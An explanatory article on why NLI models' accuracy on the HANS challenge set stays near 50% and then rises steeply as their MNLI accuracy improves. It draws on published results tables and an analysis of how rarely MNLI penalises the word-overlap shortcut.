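# Flat-then-rising accuracy on HANS and other natural language inference challenge sets

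## Natural language inference, the HANS test and the straight-line expectation

Flat-then-rising accuracy on HANS is a pattern in how language models generalise beyond their training data. HANS is a test of natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A crude shortcut, answering "it follows" whenever the second sentence reuses the words of the first, gives the right answer for exactly half of its sentence pairs. When researchers train a series of models on MNLI, a large English dataset for the same task, and plot each model's MNLI accuracy against its HANS accuracy, HANS accuracy stays near 50% while MNLI accuracy improves by more than ten percentage points, then climbs steeply instead of rising steadily throughout. The climb occurs mostly among models with more or better pretraining. Over the flat stretch, MNLI accuracy doesn't show whether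 a model still relies on the shortcut.

### The task and its training data

In NLI a model receives a premise and a hypothesis and outputs one of three labels. *Entailment* means that the premise implies the truth of the hypothesis, *contradiction* that the hypothesis is false if the premise is true, and *neutral* covers everything else. These three pairs come from MNLI:

| Label | Premise | Hypothesis |
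| --- | --- | --- |
| Entailment | At 8:34, the Boston Center controller received a third transmission from American 11 | The Boston Center controller got a third transmission from American 11. |
| Neutral | I am a lacto-vegetarian. | I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy. |
| Contradiction | Met my first girlfriend that way. | I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later. |

The labels record human judgement, and people sometimes disagree. One of the four people who checked the cheese pair chose entailment.

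Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced MNLI, the Multi-Genre NLI dataset, in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. They took premises from ten genres of written and spoken English, including government reports, telephone calls, travel guides and fiction, and paid crowdworkers to write the hypotheses. For each premise, a worker wrote one sentence that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect, so the three labels are about equally common. The dataset has about 433,000 pairs, including 392,702 for training. Only five of the ten genres appear in the training pairs. The "matched" part of the development set covers those five, and the "mismatched" part covers the others. Always giving the most common label scores 36.5% on matched test pairs, and the best of the three neural networks they tried scored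 72.3%.

Researchers train most later models in two stages. In pretraining, a network learns from a large body of general text, typically by predicting hidden words. BERT, the Google model used in much of the work on HANS, was trained to do this and to classify whether one sentence followed another in the source text. In fine-tuning, researchers add a small output layer that scores each label, then adjust the whole network on MNLI pairs. Some older models were trained on MNLI alone, without pretraining.

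In-distribution (ID) accuracy is measured on held-out examples collected in the same way as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy on examples from a different source or constructed in a different way. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), a study of many BERT models fine-tuned on the same data, measured ID accuracy on the matched development set of MNLI and OOD accuracy on HANS. This is the usual choice, and the two accuracies are the axes of the curve.

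### The construction of HANS

A model could label the Boston Center pair correctly without working out what either sentence means, because every word of the hypothesis except "got" is already in the premise. MNLI accuracy cannot tell such a model from one that understands the sentences. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to separate them. They defined three heuristics, each a fallible rule for answering "entailment":

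- The lexical overlap heuristic: a premise entails any hypothesis made of words from the premise.
- The subsequence heuristic: a premise entails any unbroken run of its own words.
- The constituent heuristic: a premise entails any complete subtree of its parse tree, which in practice means a whole phrase or clause.

The rules are nested. Every constituent of the premise is an unbroken run of words, and every such run consists of words from the premise, so a model that follows the broadest rule, lexical overlap, also makes the errors of the narrower two. Each rule suits a kind of model in use at the time. A model that ignores word order might adopt the lexical overlap rule, one that processes words in sequence might adopt the subsequence rule, and one that works from a parse tree might adopt the constituent rule.

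For every heuristic HANS has pairs on which the rule works and pairs on which it fails:

| Heuristic | Entailment half: the rule works | Non-entailment half: the rule fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lexical overlap | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| Subsequence | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |
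| Constituent | Before the actor slept, the senator ran. → The actor slept. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. |

In the failing subsequence pair, the premise ends with "the lawyer danced", but the senator is the one who danced. The two constituent pairs share a hypothesis, which follows only from the premise that opens with "before", because "before" presents the actor's sleep as a fact and "if" does not.

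McCoy and colleagues generated the pairs from templates. One template is "The N₁ P the N₂ V → The N₂ V", where N stands for a noun, P for a preposition and V for a verb. It produces pairs such as "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". Each heuristic has five templates that support it and five that contradict it. Each template has 1,000 pairs, which makes 10,000 pairs per heuristic and 30,000 in all, half of them in each column of the table. The three groups don't overlap, since no lexical overlap item is also a subsequence or constituent case, and no subsequence item is also a constituent case.

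Templates also made it possible to control for plausibility and for verb frames, the grammatical patterns in which a verb can occur. If the test had paired "The student read the book" with "The book read the student", a model could have rejected the hypothesis simply because books do not read. HANS therefore uses nouns that are believable in the roles the templates give them. Verb frames matter because a model must know that "believed" can take a whole clause as its object to see that "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer". Testing this would be unfair if the training data only showed "believed" with a simple noun phrase, so HANS uses only verbs that occur at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in every relevant frame. These controls make an error on HANS hard to attribute to strange content or to grammar missing from the training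 data.

HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, and a "neutral" or "contradiction" answer counts as non-entailment. Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) point out in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* that a model relying exclusively on word overlap would score 50%. It would get the entailment half entirely right and the other half entirely wrong. Random guessing would also score 50%. A model that answers "entailment" on a share *p* of the pairs in each half has an accuracy of *p* on the entailment half and 1 − *p* on the other, and the mean is 50% whatever *p* is. The overall score rises above 50% only if the model answers "entailment" more often on the entailment half than on the other. Telling a shortcut from guessing therefore requires the accuracy on each half separately. The models that McCoy and colleagues tested in 2019 nearly always answered "entailment".

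People find HANS harder than MNLI, but their errors are not concentrated in one label as the models' are. Ninety-five crowdworkers averaged 76% on a sample of the pairs, while crowdworkers from the same population averaged 92% on MNLI in an earlier study. Three linguists who did not know the project averaged 97%. The crowdworkers scored 75% on entailment pairs and 77% on non-entailment pairs, so the shortcut is unlikely to explain their errors. The linguists' score also suggests that faulty items are not the reason models score near 50%.

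### The straight-line expectation

The usual expectation about how OOD accuracy should change comes from image recognition. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 models built for ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. One of their OOD tests was ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that an earlier team had collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. The standard models all did worse on the new photographs, but their accuracy on the old ones predicted their accuracy on the new ones almost perfectly. The straight-line fit had an *r*² of 1.00, where 1 means the line accounts for all the variation.

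Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found the same regularity much more widely, in experiments with more than 3,000 trained models. The fit had an *R*² of 0.997 for 1,060 models trained on the small-image dataset CIFAR-10 and tested on a reproduction of it, and 0.984 for models tested on satellite photographs from later years. Nearest-neighbour classifiers fell on the same line as modern neural networks. Longer training or more data of the same kind moved a model along the line rather than off it.

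The line is straight only after a change of scale:

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = *a* · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + *b*

Here *a* is the slope, *b* the offset, and Φ the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Its inverse Φ⁻¹, the probit transform, maps 50% to 0, 84% to about 1 and 98% to about 2. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a straight line in raw percentages can hold only over a limited range. The transform removes that limit by stretching the ends of the scale. Taori and colleagues used the similar logit transform, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). For several image shifts, Miller and colleagues conjectured that the formula predicts OOD accuracy to within one percentage point for models trained only on the ID data.

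Suppose such a line, drawn on probit-scaled axes, has a slope of 1 and passes through 50% on HANS at 72% on MNLI. A model with 84% on MNLI should then score about 66% on HANS. If it still scores 50%, the slope between 72% and 84% on MNLI is zero.

The regularity also appears in language tasks. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, wrote four new test sets for SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, and ran over 100 existing models on them. They scored the models by F1, which measures the word overlap between a model's answer and the reference answer. Scores dropped by an average of 3.8 points on newspaper articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews. Even without a transform, the relation between new and original scores was close to linear, with slopes between 0.92 and 1.36 across the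 four sets and *R*² between 0.89 and 0.99.

The straight-line trend also holds within NLI. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) covers models from the GPT, OPT and Llama families, fine-tuned on MNLI and tested on its mismatched genres and on SNLI, an older NLI dataset based on image captions. The models were pretrained on different texts, but they all lay on one line. This comparison is important for HANS because it involves the same task and fine-tuning data, and it shows that neither is enough to break the trend.

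Once there is a line, it can serve as a baseline. Taori and colleagues define the effective robustness of a model *f* as

ρ(*f*) = acc₂(*f*) − β(acc₁(*f*))

where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted test, and β gives the shifted accuracy that ordinary models with the same standard accuracy reach. They illustrate the need for it with two models. One scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, the other 90% and 76%. The second is a point better on the shifted test, but it should have been better, given its lead of ten points on the standard one. If the baseline were 70% for the first model and 82% for the second (figures invented here), their effective robustness would be +5 and −6 points. In the ImageNet experiments most attempts to make models robust left ρ near zero. Training on larger and more varied data sometimes raised it, though on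 the shifts that came from differently collected datasets such as ImageNetV2 the gains were small and inconsistent.

On HANS, effective robustness depends heavily on the choice of baseline. If β comes from models on the flat segment, it is 50% throughout, and a model with 70% on HANS has an effective robustness of 20 points. A line fitted through all models, including those on the rising segment, would give a different figure. Instead of fitting a line, Liu and colleagues train models on subsamples of different sizes, interpolate between the results, and compare OOD accuracy at equal ID accuracy.

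### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues' 2021 study includes a simple mathematical case in which the line has to appear, and it helps to see why HANS might be different. Two classes form round Gaussian clouds in *d* dimensions, with centres at **μ** and −**μ** and spread σ. A linear classifier with weights **θ** then has accuracy Φ(**θ**·**μ** / σ‖**θ**‖). Now let the shifted data have centres at ±(α**μ** + *s***Δ**) and spread γσ, where **Δ** is a random direction and *s* the distance moved along it. Accuracy becomes

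Φ((α **θ**·**μ** + *s* **θ**·**Δ**) / γσ‖**θ**‖)

In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed **θ**, so the term with **Δ** nearly vanishes. The remaining terms give a straight line on the probit scale with slope α/γ, and the deviation from this line shrinks in proportion to 1/√*d*.

The argument requires **Δ** to be independent of the classifier. If someone who knows the models picks the direction, the relation can be highly non-linear. If the pretraining data carry information about **Δ**, pretrained models can lie above the line. Both exceptions seem relevant to HANS. Its templates were chosen to oppose a shortcut that MNLI models were expected to use, and pretraining on general text plausibly teaches models things about word order and clauses that help very little on MNLI. This is an analogy, since fine-tuned language models are not linear classifiers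 on Gaussian clouds, but it makes a straight line on HANS a less safe assumption.

Many real shifts also don't produce a good line. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% ID accuracy ranged from about 50% to 95% OOD on tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data. *GLUE-X* (2022), a collection of OOD tests for language understanding, shows a linear trend overall but an extremely weak one for two datasets of paraphrases and duplicate questions. On three NLI benchmarks with severe shifts, OOD accuracy even fell as ID accuracy rose, according to published results cited in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022). Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to produce such a reversal, and that shortcut features can contribute to it.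 The straight line is therefore best treated as a strong default for mild shifts.

The closest parallel to the HANS curve in image classification comes from ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 network had misclassified them. Taori and colleagues found a "knee" in the plot of ImageNet-A accuracy against ImageNet accuracy. Models less accurate than the ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while among highly accurate models, each additional percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. The selection explains the knee, because the photographs are by design ones that a model of that strength gets wrong. HANS pairs were generated from templates and not selected by any model's errors, so where its curve bends needs another explanation.

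When the line is flat and then rises, models on the flat segment may be getting better at MNLI in ways unrelated to the shortcut. Or they may be slowly acquiring what HANS requires, with no effect on their answers until they pass some threshold.

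## How HANS accuracy moves as MNLI accuracy rises

Choosing between these two explanations requires knowing how flat the HANS accuracy curve is at first, where it starts to rise, and how steeply it climbs. Most of the numbers come from three studies published between 2019 and 2021.

### The first four models

McCoy and colleagues tested four models on HANS, three of which had no pretraining. The Decomposable Attention model (DA) matches words in the premise with those in the hypothesis and has no information about their order. ESIM reads each sentence as a sequence of words, and SPINN combines words into phrases according to a parse tree. The fourth, BERT-base, is the smaller of the two standard BERT models and has 110 million parameters.

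SPINN scored 67% on the MNLI test set, DA 72%, ESIM 77% and BERT 84%. On the entailment half of HANS, every model scored at least 93% for each of the three heuristics. On the non-entailment half, DA and ESIM scored at most 3% for each heuristic. SPINN scored 2% on lexical overlap pairs, 6% on subsequence pairs and 11% on constituent pairs, and BERT scored 16%, 4% and 16% on the same groups. Averaged over these three equal-sized groups, non-entailment accuracy was 6% for SPINN, 2% for DA, 1% for ESIM and 12% for BERT. Balanced HANS accuracy was 51% for SPINN, 50% for DA and ESIM, and 55% for BERT.

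SPINN and BERT are 17 points apart on MNLI but only four points apart on HANS. SPINN had the lowest MNLI accuracy of the four models, yet it did better than DA and ESIM on the non-entailment half of HANS. McCoy and colleagues suggest that SPINN's parse trees helped. In "The doctor near the actor danced", the words "the actor danced" do not form a unit in SPINN's input, whereas a model that reads from left to right might treat them as one.

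BERT's 12% accuracy was very uneven across sentence types. It correctly rejected about half of the pairs like "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. → The senators ran" and 39% of pairs like "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. → The presidents saw the tourists." But it scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The senators mentioned the artist. → The artist mentioned the senators", and on the corresponding passive sentences. So at 84% on MNLI, BERT had started to depart from the shortcut for a few kinds of sentence but still followed it completely for others.

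### The curve up to 90% on MNLI

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, extended the series to stronger models. They fine-tuned each model for 20 passes through the training data (epochs), kept the version with the best MNLI accuracy, and averaged the results over five random seeds. For comparison, they trained a BERT-base network on MNLI with no pretraining. Their strongest models were two versions of RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained on about 160 GB of text instead of 16 GB.

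Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, added points to the lower part of the curve by testing four small BERT models, from BERT-tiny (4.4 million parameters) to BERT-medium (41.7 million). They also tested ALBERT, a variant that saves parameters by sharing them within the network. They fine-tuned every model with both the standard trainer from Hugging Face's Transformers library and their own program, using the same optimiser and similar learning rates.

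Each cell of the table gives MNLI accuracy followed by balanced HANS accuracy, in per cent.

| Model | McCoy and colleagues | Tu and colleagues | Bhargava and colleagues, standard trainer | Bhargava and colleagues, own trainer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SPINN | 67 / 51 | | | |
| DA | 72 / 50 | | | |
| ESIM | 77 / 50 | 78.1 / 49.1 | | |
| BERT-base, no pretraining | | 67.9 / 49.9 | | |
| BERT-tiny | | | 64.5 / 50.0 | 67.4 / 50.0 |
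| BERT-mini | | | 72.3 / 51.0 | 76.3 / 52.3 |
| BERT-small | | | 76.5 / 50.4 | 78.4 / 51.1 |
| BERT-medium | | | 79.6 / 51.0 | 80.0 / 52.0 |
| BERT-base | 84 / 55 | 84.5 / 62.5 | 83.7 / 54.0 | 84.0 / 69.0 |
| BERT-large | | 86.2 / 71.4 | 85.9 / 72.0 | 86.5 / 77.8 |
| RoBERTa-base | | 87.4 / 74.1 | 87.5 / 73.1 | 87.5 / 77.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | | 89.1 / 77.1 | 90.3 / 80.0 | 90.0 / 82.1 |
| ALBERT-base | | | 83.1 / 66.6 | 84.2 / 69.2 |
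| ALBERT-large | | | 85.1 / 70.6 | 85.5 / 70.5 |

The ESIM figures in the Tu column come from earlier work that Tu et al. cite. The MNLI scores in the first column are for the test set, and most of the other MNLI scores are for the matched development set, but the difference is too small to affect the shape of the curve.

Every model below 81% on MNLI scores between 49% and 53% on HANS. HANS accuracy is also flat at MNLI accuracies below those in the table. Bhargava and colleagues tried Siamese networks, which encode the premise and the hypothesis separately and then compare them. These scored from 51% to 79% on MNLI, depending on the encoder and on whether its weights were frozen during fine-tuning, but their HANS accuracy barely changed and never reached 53%.

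An average near 50% could also come from guessing, and Bhargava and colleagues don't report separate accuracies for the two halves of HANS. Random guessing on 30,000 pairs would typically make accuracy vary by about 0.3 percentage points from run to run, but BERT-tiny's standard deviation over five runs was 0.02 points. So BERT-tiny probably gives almost every pair the same label, which is what the word-overlap shortcut would produce.

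### Slopes of the two segments

The results from Bhargava and colleagues' own trainer make it easy to compare the two segments. From BERT-tiny to BERT-medium:

(52.0 − 50.0) / (80.0 − 67.4) = 2.0 / 12.6 ≈ 0.16 HANS points per MNLI point

From BERT-medium to RoBERTa-large:

(82.05 − 52.0) / (90.0 − 80.0) ≈ 30 / 10 = 3.0 HANS points per MNLI point

The slope increases by a factor of about 19. With the standard trainer, the corresponding slopes are 0.07 and 2.7. In Tu and colleagues' results, HANS accuracy falls by 0.8 points from BERT without pretraining to ESIM, although MNLI accuracy rises by 10 points. From ESIM to RoBERTa-large, HANS accuracy rises by 28 points and MNLI accuracy by 11, a slope of 2.5. The three sets of experiments show a similar overall shape.

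The results from the two trainers agree less on where in the rising segment HANS accuracy rises fastest. With their own trainer, Bhargava and colleagues found the largest jump between BERT-medium and BERT-base, where accuracy rose 17 points on HANS and four on MNLI. With the standard trainer, HANS accuracy rose only three points between those models, and the largest jump came between BERT-base and BERT-large, where accuracy rose 18 points on HANS and about two on MNLI. In both cases, the rise slows after the jump. From BERT-large to RoBERTa-large, HANS accuracy rises 1.2 points per MNLI point with one trainer and 1.8 with the other. With Bhargava and colleagues' own trainer, RoBERTa-base scores one point higher than BERT-large on MNLI and about the same on HANS.

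### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

All the models in the table date from 2020 or earlier and are small by current standards. The curve shows how such models behaved after fine-tuning on one dataset. Recent papers that use them as baselines report much the same numbers.

In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025), ten fine-tuning runs of BERT-base averaged 84% accuracy on MNLI and 52% on HANS. The resulting models labelled 94.7% of HANS pairs as entailment, which, combined with the 52% accuracy, implies that they got about 97% of the entailment half right and 7% of the non-entailment half, close to the 2019 result. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) reports 84.6% on MNLI and 59.0% on HANS for BERT, and 90.2% and 77.3% for DeBERTa-v3-base, a later model of the same general kind. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reports HANS accuracies of 52.4% for BERT-base and 74.5%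 for RoBERTa-base.

In Alavi's results, almost all of DeBERTa's gain over BERT on HANS came from the non-entailment half, where the shortcut fails. Accuracy on that half was 20.0% for BERT and 54.8% for DeBERTa, so DeBERTa still got 45% of those pairs wrong despite 90% accuracy on MNLI. The overall scores imply that accuracy on the entailment half was about 98% for BERT and nearly 100% for DeBERTa.

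These baselines start at BERT's level, so they confirm the bend and the climb but add little about the flat segment below 80%, where the evidence still dates from 2019 to 2021. Newer language models can also score partway up the climb. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), a LLaMA model and a Qwen model fine-tuned on a small part of MNLI scored 39.2% and 45.1% on the non-entailment half of HANS. Even with perfect scores on the entailment half, their balanced accuracy would be only about 70% and 73%. However, the small training set makes these results hard to compare directly with those in the table.

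### The spread at the bend

HANS accuracy starts to rise at BERT-base. Papers report widely different HANS accuracies for this model, even though its MNLI accuracy is always about 84%. Min and colleagues report an average of about 52% on HANS, as do Ravuru and Srivastava. Alavi reports 59%, and Tu and colleagues report 62.5%. *DBR* (2025), a paper on a method for reducing shortcut use, lists 62.4% for plain fine-tuning. Bhargava and colleagues got 54% with the standard trainer and 69% with their own.

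The comparison between their two trainers is the most informative because the same people ran both. With one trainer, accuracy was 83.7% on MNLI and 54.0% on HANS. With the other, it was 84.0% on MNLI and 69.0% on HANS. The 15-point gap on HANS is much larger than the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.8 points over three runs with the standard trainer and 4 points over 16 runs with their own. The difference on MNLI is also much too small to explain the gap, since even at the steepest slope in the table, about eight HANS points per MNLI point, an extra 0.3 points on MNLI would correspond to only two or three points on HANS.

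The architecture was the same, so Bhargava and colleagues treat the result as an example of how much implementation details can matter. They suggest that batch size, the number of training pairs a model processes before each update, may explain why their own trainer also gave more variable results. The length of fine-tuning matters too. Even runs that differ only in their random seed can produce very different results. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, accuracy on the non-entailment lexical overlap pairs ranged from 5% to 55% across such runs.

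Away from the point where HANS accuracy starts to rise, the two trainers mostly get similar results. Their HANS scores differ by one point for BERT-medium, two for RoBERTa-large, and about five or six for BERT-large and RoBERTa-base. The difference is largest at BERT-base and shrinks on both sides. An MNLI score of 75% is therefore a good predictor of a low HANS score, but a score of 84% is a poor predictor of HANS performance.

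The fine-tuning method can also change where HANS accuracy starts to rise. Bhargava and colleagues tried adapters, small trainable layers added to a pretrained network whose original weights stay fixed. RoBERTa-base with adapters scored 86.3% on MNLI but only 57.2% on HANS. BERT-large, with ordinary fine-tuning in the standard trainer, scored slightly lower on MNLI, at 85.9%, but reached 72.0% on HANS. RoBERTa-large with adapters scored 90.4% on MNLI and 75.9% on HANS. The curve for adapters seems to have the same shape but to start rising at a higher MNLI accuracy, though each of these results comes from a single run.

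### A threshold or a gradual turn

Bhargava and colleagues write that the improvement from larger models "occurs only past a certain threshold", which fits their BERT series fairly well. BERT-medium has more than nine times as many parameters as BERT-tiny but scores one or two points higher on HANS, while the next two sizes add around 20 points.

It is harder to say what quantity the threshold would apply to. It can't be a fixed number of parameters, because ALBERT-base has only 11 million, fewer than BERT-small, and scores 66.6% on HANS with the standard trainer, an exception that Bhargava and colleagues point out themselves. It can't be a fixed level of MNLI accuracy either. With that trainer, ALBERT-base scores slightly lower than BERT-base on MNLI (83.1% against 83.7%) but more than 12 points higher on HANS. The results with adapters are another counterexample. If there is a threshold,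 it must be in something that is only roughly related to MNLI accuracy and model size.

The data are also too sparse to establish whether the turn is sharp. Bhargava and colleagues, using their own trainer, have no ordinary fine-tuned model between 80% and 84% on MNLI, and the results of Tu and colleagues have a gap from 78% to 84%. These points would fit either a sudden jump at 82% or a smooth acceleration starting at 80%. The models on either side of the gap may also differ in more than size, because one group of researchers released the four small BERTs below the gap and another released BERT-base and BERT-large above it.

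Some evidence suggests that the change from flat to rising accuracy is gradual. BERT-base in the standard trainer scores 54.0%, three points above BERT-medium, a small difference but clearly larger than the variation between runs. The 2019 results also suggest a gradual change, because BERT had made progress on some of the 15 templates in the non-entailment half of HANS while scoring zero on others. Average accuracy across the templates would rise smoothly even if accuracy on each one jumped abruptly, as long as the jumps happened at different times.

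More models of the same size and type would help settle the question. Training one pretrained model on subsamples of different sizes, as Liu and colleagues did in 2022, gives more closely spaced points than comparing existing models.

### The curve on a transformed axis

The straight lines found in image classification appear on probit or logit scales, so part of the bend could in principle be an effect of plotting raw percentages. The published scores are enough to check this. On the probit scale, with the results from Bhargava and colleagues' own trainer, the two slopes become:

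BERT-tiny to BERT-medium: (0.05 − 0.00) / (0.84 − 0.45) ≈ 0.13

BERT-medium to RoBERTa-large: (0.92 − 0.05) / (1.28 − 0.84) ≈ 2.0

The ratio between them falls from about 19 to about 15, and it is nearly the same on the logit scale. The transform makes little difference because HANS accuracies between 50% and 82% are in the middle of the scale, where the transform is almost linear.

This check has a weakness, because the floor on HANS for a model that follows the shortcut is 50%, where the probit transform doesn't stretch the scale. One way to avoid this is to estimate accuracy on the non-entailment half alone. If accuracy on the entailment half is close to 100%, as it was for most of the models with known results for each half, the estimate is twice the balanced accuracy minus 100. This gives about 5% for BERT-mini (probit −1.7), 2% for BERT-small (−2.0), 4% for BERT-medium (−1.8) and 38%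 for BERT-base (−0.3). The three smaller models still show no upward trend between 76% and 80% on MNLI, and HANS accuracy still jumps at BERT-base. BERT-tiny's estimate is about 0%, which has no finite probit value, so the lowest part of the curve can't be compared in the same way.

At the upper end, the probit transform makes the curve look more ordinary. Between BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, the probit slope of balanced HANS accuracy is 0.9 with Bhargava and colleagues' own trainer, 1.1 with the standard one, and 1.2 in Tu and colleagues' results. Each slope comes from only two models, but one would expect a value near 1 from a mild shift with no shortcut involved.

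The choice of models matters more than the choice of axis. A line from BERT-tiny to RoBERTa-large has a probit slope of 1.1, which would look normal to someone who had tested only those two models. The line predicts a HANS accuracy of 67% for BERT-medium, which scored 52%.

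## Why the curve starts flat: the word-overlap shortcut costs almost nothing on MNLI

A model that always follows the shortcut scores (100 + 0)/2 = 50% on HANS, whatever its MNLI accuracy. In every HANS pair, the hypothesis uses only words from the premise, which is true of very few MNLI pairs. As long as training does little to discourage the shortcut, a model can get much better at the rest of MNLI without changing its answers on HANS, so its MNLI accuracy can rise from 65% to 80% while its HANS accuracy stays at 50%.

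### How rarely MNLI contradicts the shortcut

McCoy and colleagues counted how many MNLI training pairs support each of their three heuristics and how many contradict it. Because the heuristics are nested, the lexical overlap counts include the subsequence counts, which include the constituent counts.

| Heuristic | Supporting pairs | Contradicting pairs | Share supporting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
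| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

The first row adds up to 2,419 pairs, or 0.6% of the training set. Of these pairs, 89% are labeled "entailment", compared with about a third of all MNLI pairs. The shortcut is therefore right more often on these pairs than any BERT model in the previous section was on MNLI as a whole.

Even the 261 counterexamples are weak evidence against the shortcut. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care. → I care." A model can get these right by learning a second crude rule, "contradiction if the premise has an extra negation", and keeping the overlap rule for everything else. The second rule doesn't help with pairs that differ only in word order, such as "The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors." The other 128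 counterexamples make up about one in 3,000 MNLI pairs. Some of them do depend on word order, such as "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency. → Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency."

The imbalance probably comes from how crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, suggest that reusing the premise's words was the easiest way to write a sentence that follows from it. McCoy and colleagues conjecture that any NLI dataset collected this way would make the shortcut attractive. There is some evidence that overlap predicts labels in other datasets too. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, tests a rule that predicts labels from the amount of overlap alone, with "entailment" for high overlap, "contradiction" for middling overlap and "neutral" for low overlap. The rule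 reached a weighted F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 57% before filtering and 40% on the hard version of the filtered data.

Tu and colleagues found more counterexamples in MNLI, 727, although they seem to define them the same way, as non-entailment pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, found 782 such pairs in a subset of just 66,000 MNLI pairs that a simple model had failed to learn or had forgotten.

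None of the three papers explains the differences, which could easily come from how each program matches words. The "subcategory" pair has full overlap only if the program ignores capital letters, and for other pairs the result depends on whether punctuation counts or whether "don't" is one word or two. So the counts are best read as a range of roughly 260 to 800.

Looser definitions of overlap give much larger numbers. Rajaee and colleagues found 6,350 non-entailment pairs with at least 80% overlap in the same subset, and these alone make up 1.6% of the whole training set. The strict shortcut doesn't apply to most of them, because the hypothesis has at least one word that isn't in the premise.

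### What the shortcut costs

MNLI accuracy is a weighted sum:

ID accuracy = (1 − *c*) · *a*₁ + *c* · *a*₂

Here *c* is the share of counterexamples with full overlap, *a*₂ the accuracy on them, and *a*₁ the accuracy on all other pairs. If *a*₁ stays the same and *a*₂ falls from 100% to zero, ID accuracy falls by exactly *c*. Assuming that counterexamples are as common in the development set as in the training set, the three counts give:

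- 261 / 392,702 ≈ 0.07 percentage points
- 727 / 392,702 ≈ 0.19 percentage points
- 782 / 392,702 ≈ 0.20 percentage points

In a development set of about 10,000 pairs, that is 7 to 20 wrong answers. Fine-tuning the same model with a different random seed changes the score by about as much. In Tu and colleagues' results, the standard deviations for pretrained models are 0.1 or 0.2 points, so someone choosing between two models by MNLI accuracy could not tell which one follows the shortcut.

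Balanced HANS accuracy has the same form, but the pairs that contradict the shortcut have a weight of one half, which is 250 to 750 times their weight in MNLI accuracy.

Training minimises a loss, not the error rate, and the loss penalises confident mistakes more than hesitant ones. The incentive is still tiny. Suppose a model gives "entailment" a probability of 89% on every pair with full overlap, which matches the true frequency. Counting the other two labels as one answer, its average cross-entropy loss on these pairs is

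−(0.89 ln 0.89 + 0.11 ln 0.11) ≈ 0.35

Full-overlap pairs make up 0.6% of the data, so they add about 0.002 to the average loss over the training set. A model that gives all three labels equal probability starts with a loss of ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Learning to handle full-overlap pairs perfectly would lower the loss by about 0.2% of its starting value, and almost any other improvement would lower it more.

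A linear model of shortcut learning by Alavi gives a rough idea of how reliable a competing cue must be to override word overlap. In this model, cues are independent given the label, and a classifier trained on unlimited data adds them up, weighting each by its log-odds of being right. McCoy and colleagues' counts give full overlap a weight of ln(2,158/261) ≈ 2.1. A word-order cue for non-entailment would outweigh it only if that cue were right more than 89% of the time. A network that had only partly learned to tell subjects from objects would therefore still predict "entailment". The 89% is only an illustration, because real networks are not linear and their cues are not independent, but it shows how a model could get better at syntax without any change in its HANS score.

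The weighted sum also implies that a model could follow the shortcut on every full-overlap pair and still score 99.8% on MNLI, so HANS accuracy could in principle stay flat almost to the right-hand edge of the plot. The small loss of MNLI accuracy explains why HANS accuracy can stay flat, but not why it starts to rise once MNLI accuracy is somewhere above 80%.

### How early the shortcut appears

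BERT does not seem to learn the shortcut during pretraining. Rajaee and colleagues turned NLI into a fill-in-the-blank task, in which BERT chooses "yes", "maybe" or "no" as the word between premise and hypothesis. They tested BERT without any NLI training and then after fine-tuning on small samples.

| Training sample size | MNLI accuracy | HANS, entailment half | HANS, non-entailment half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
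| None | 42.0 | 57.5 | 53.1 |
| 16 | 45.6 | 73.2 | 34.4 |
| 32 | 46.9 | 98.3 | 3.3 |
| 128 | 52.7 | 99.9 | 0.1 |
| 512 | 61.4 | 100 | 0.1 |

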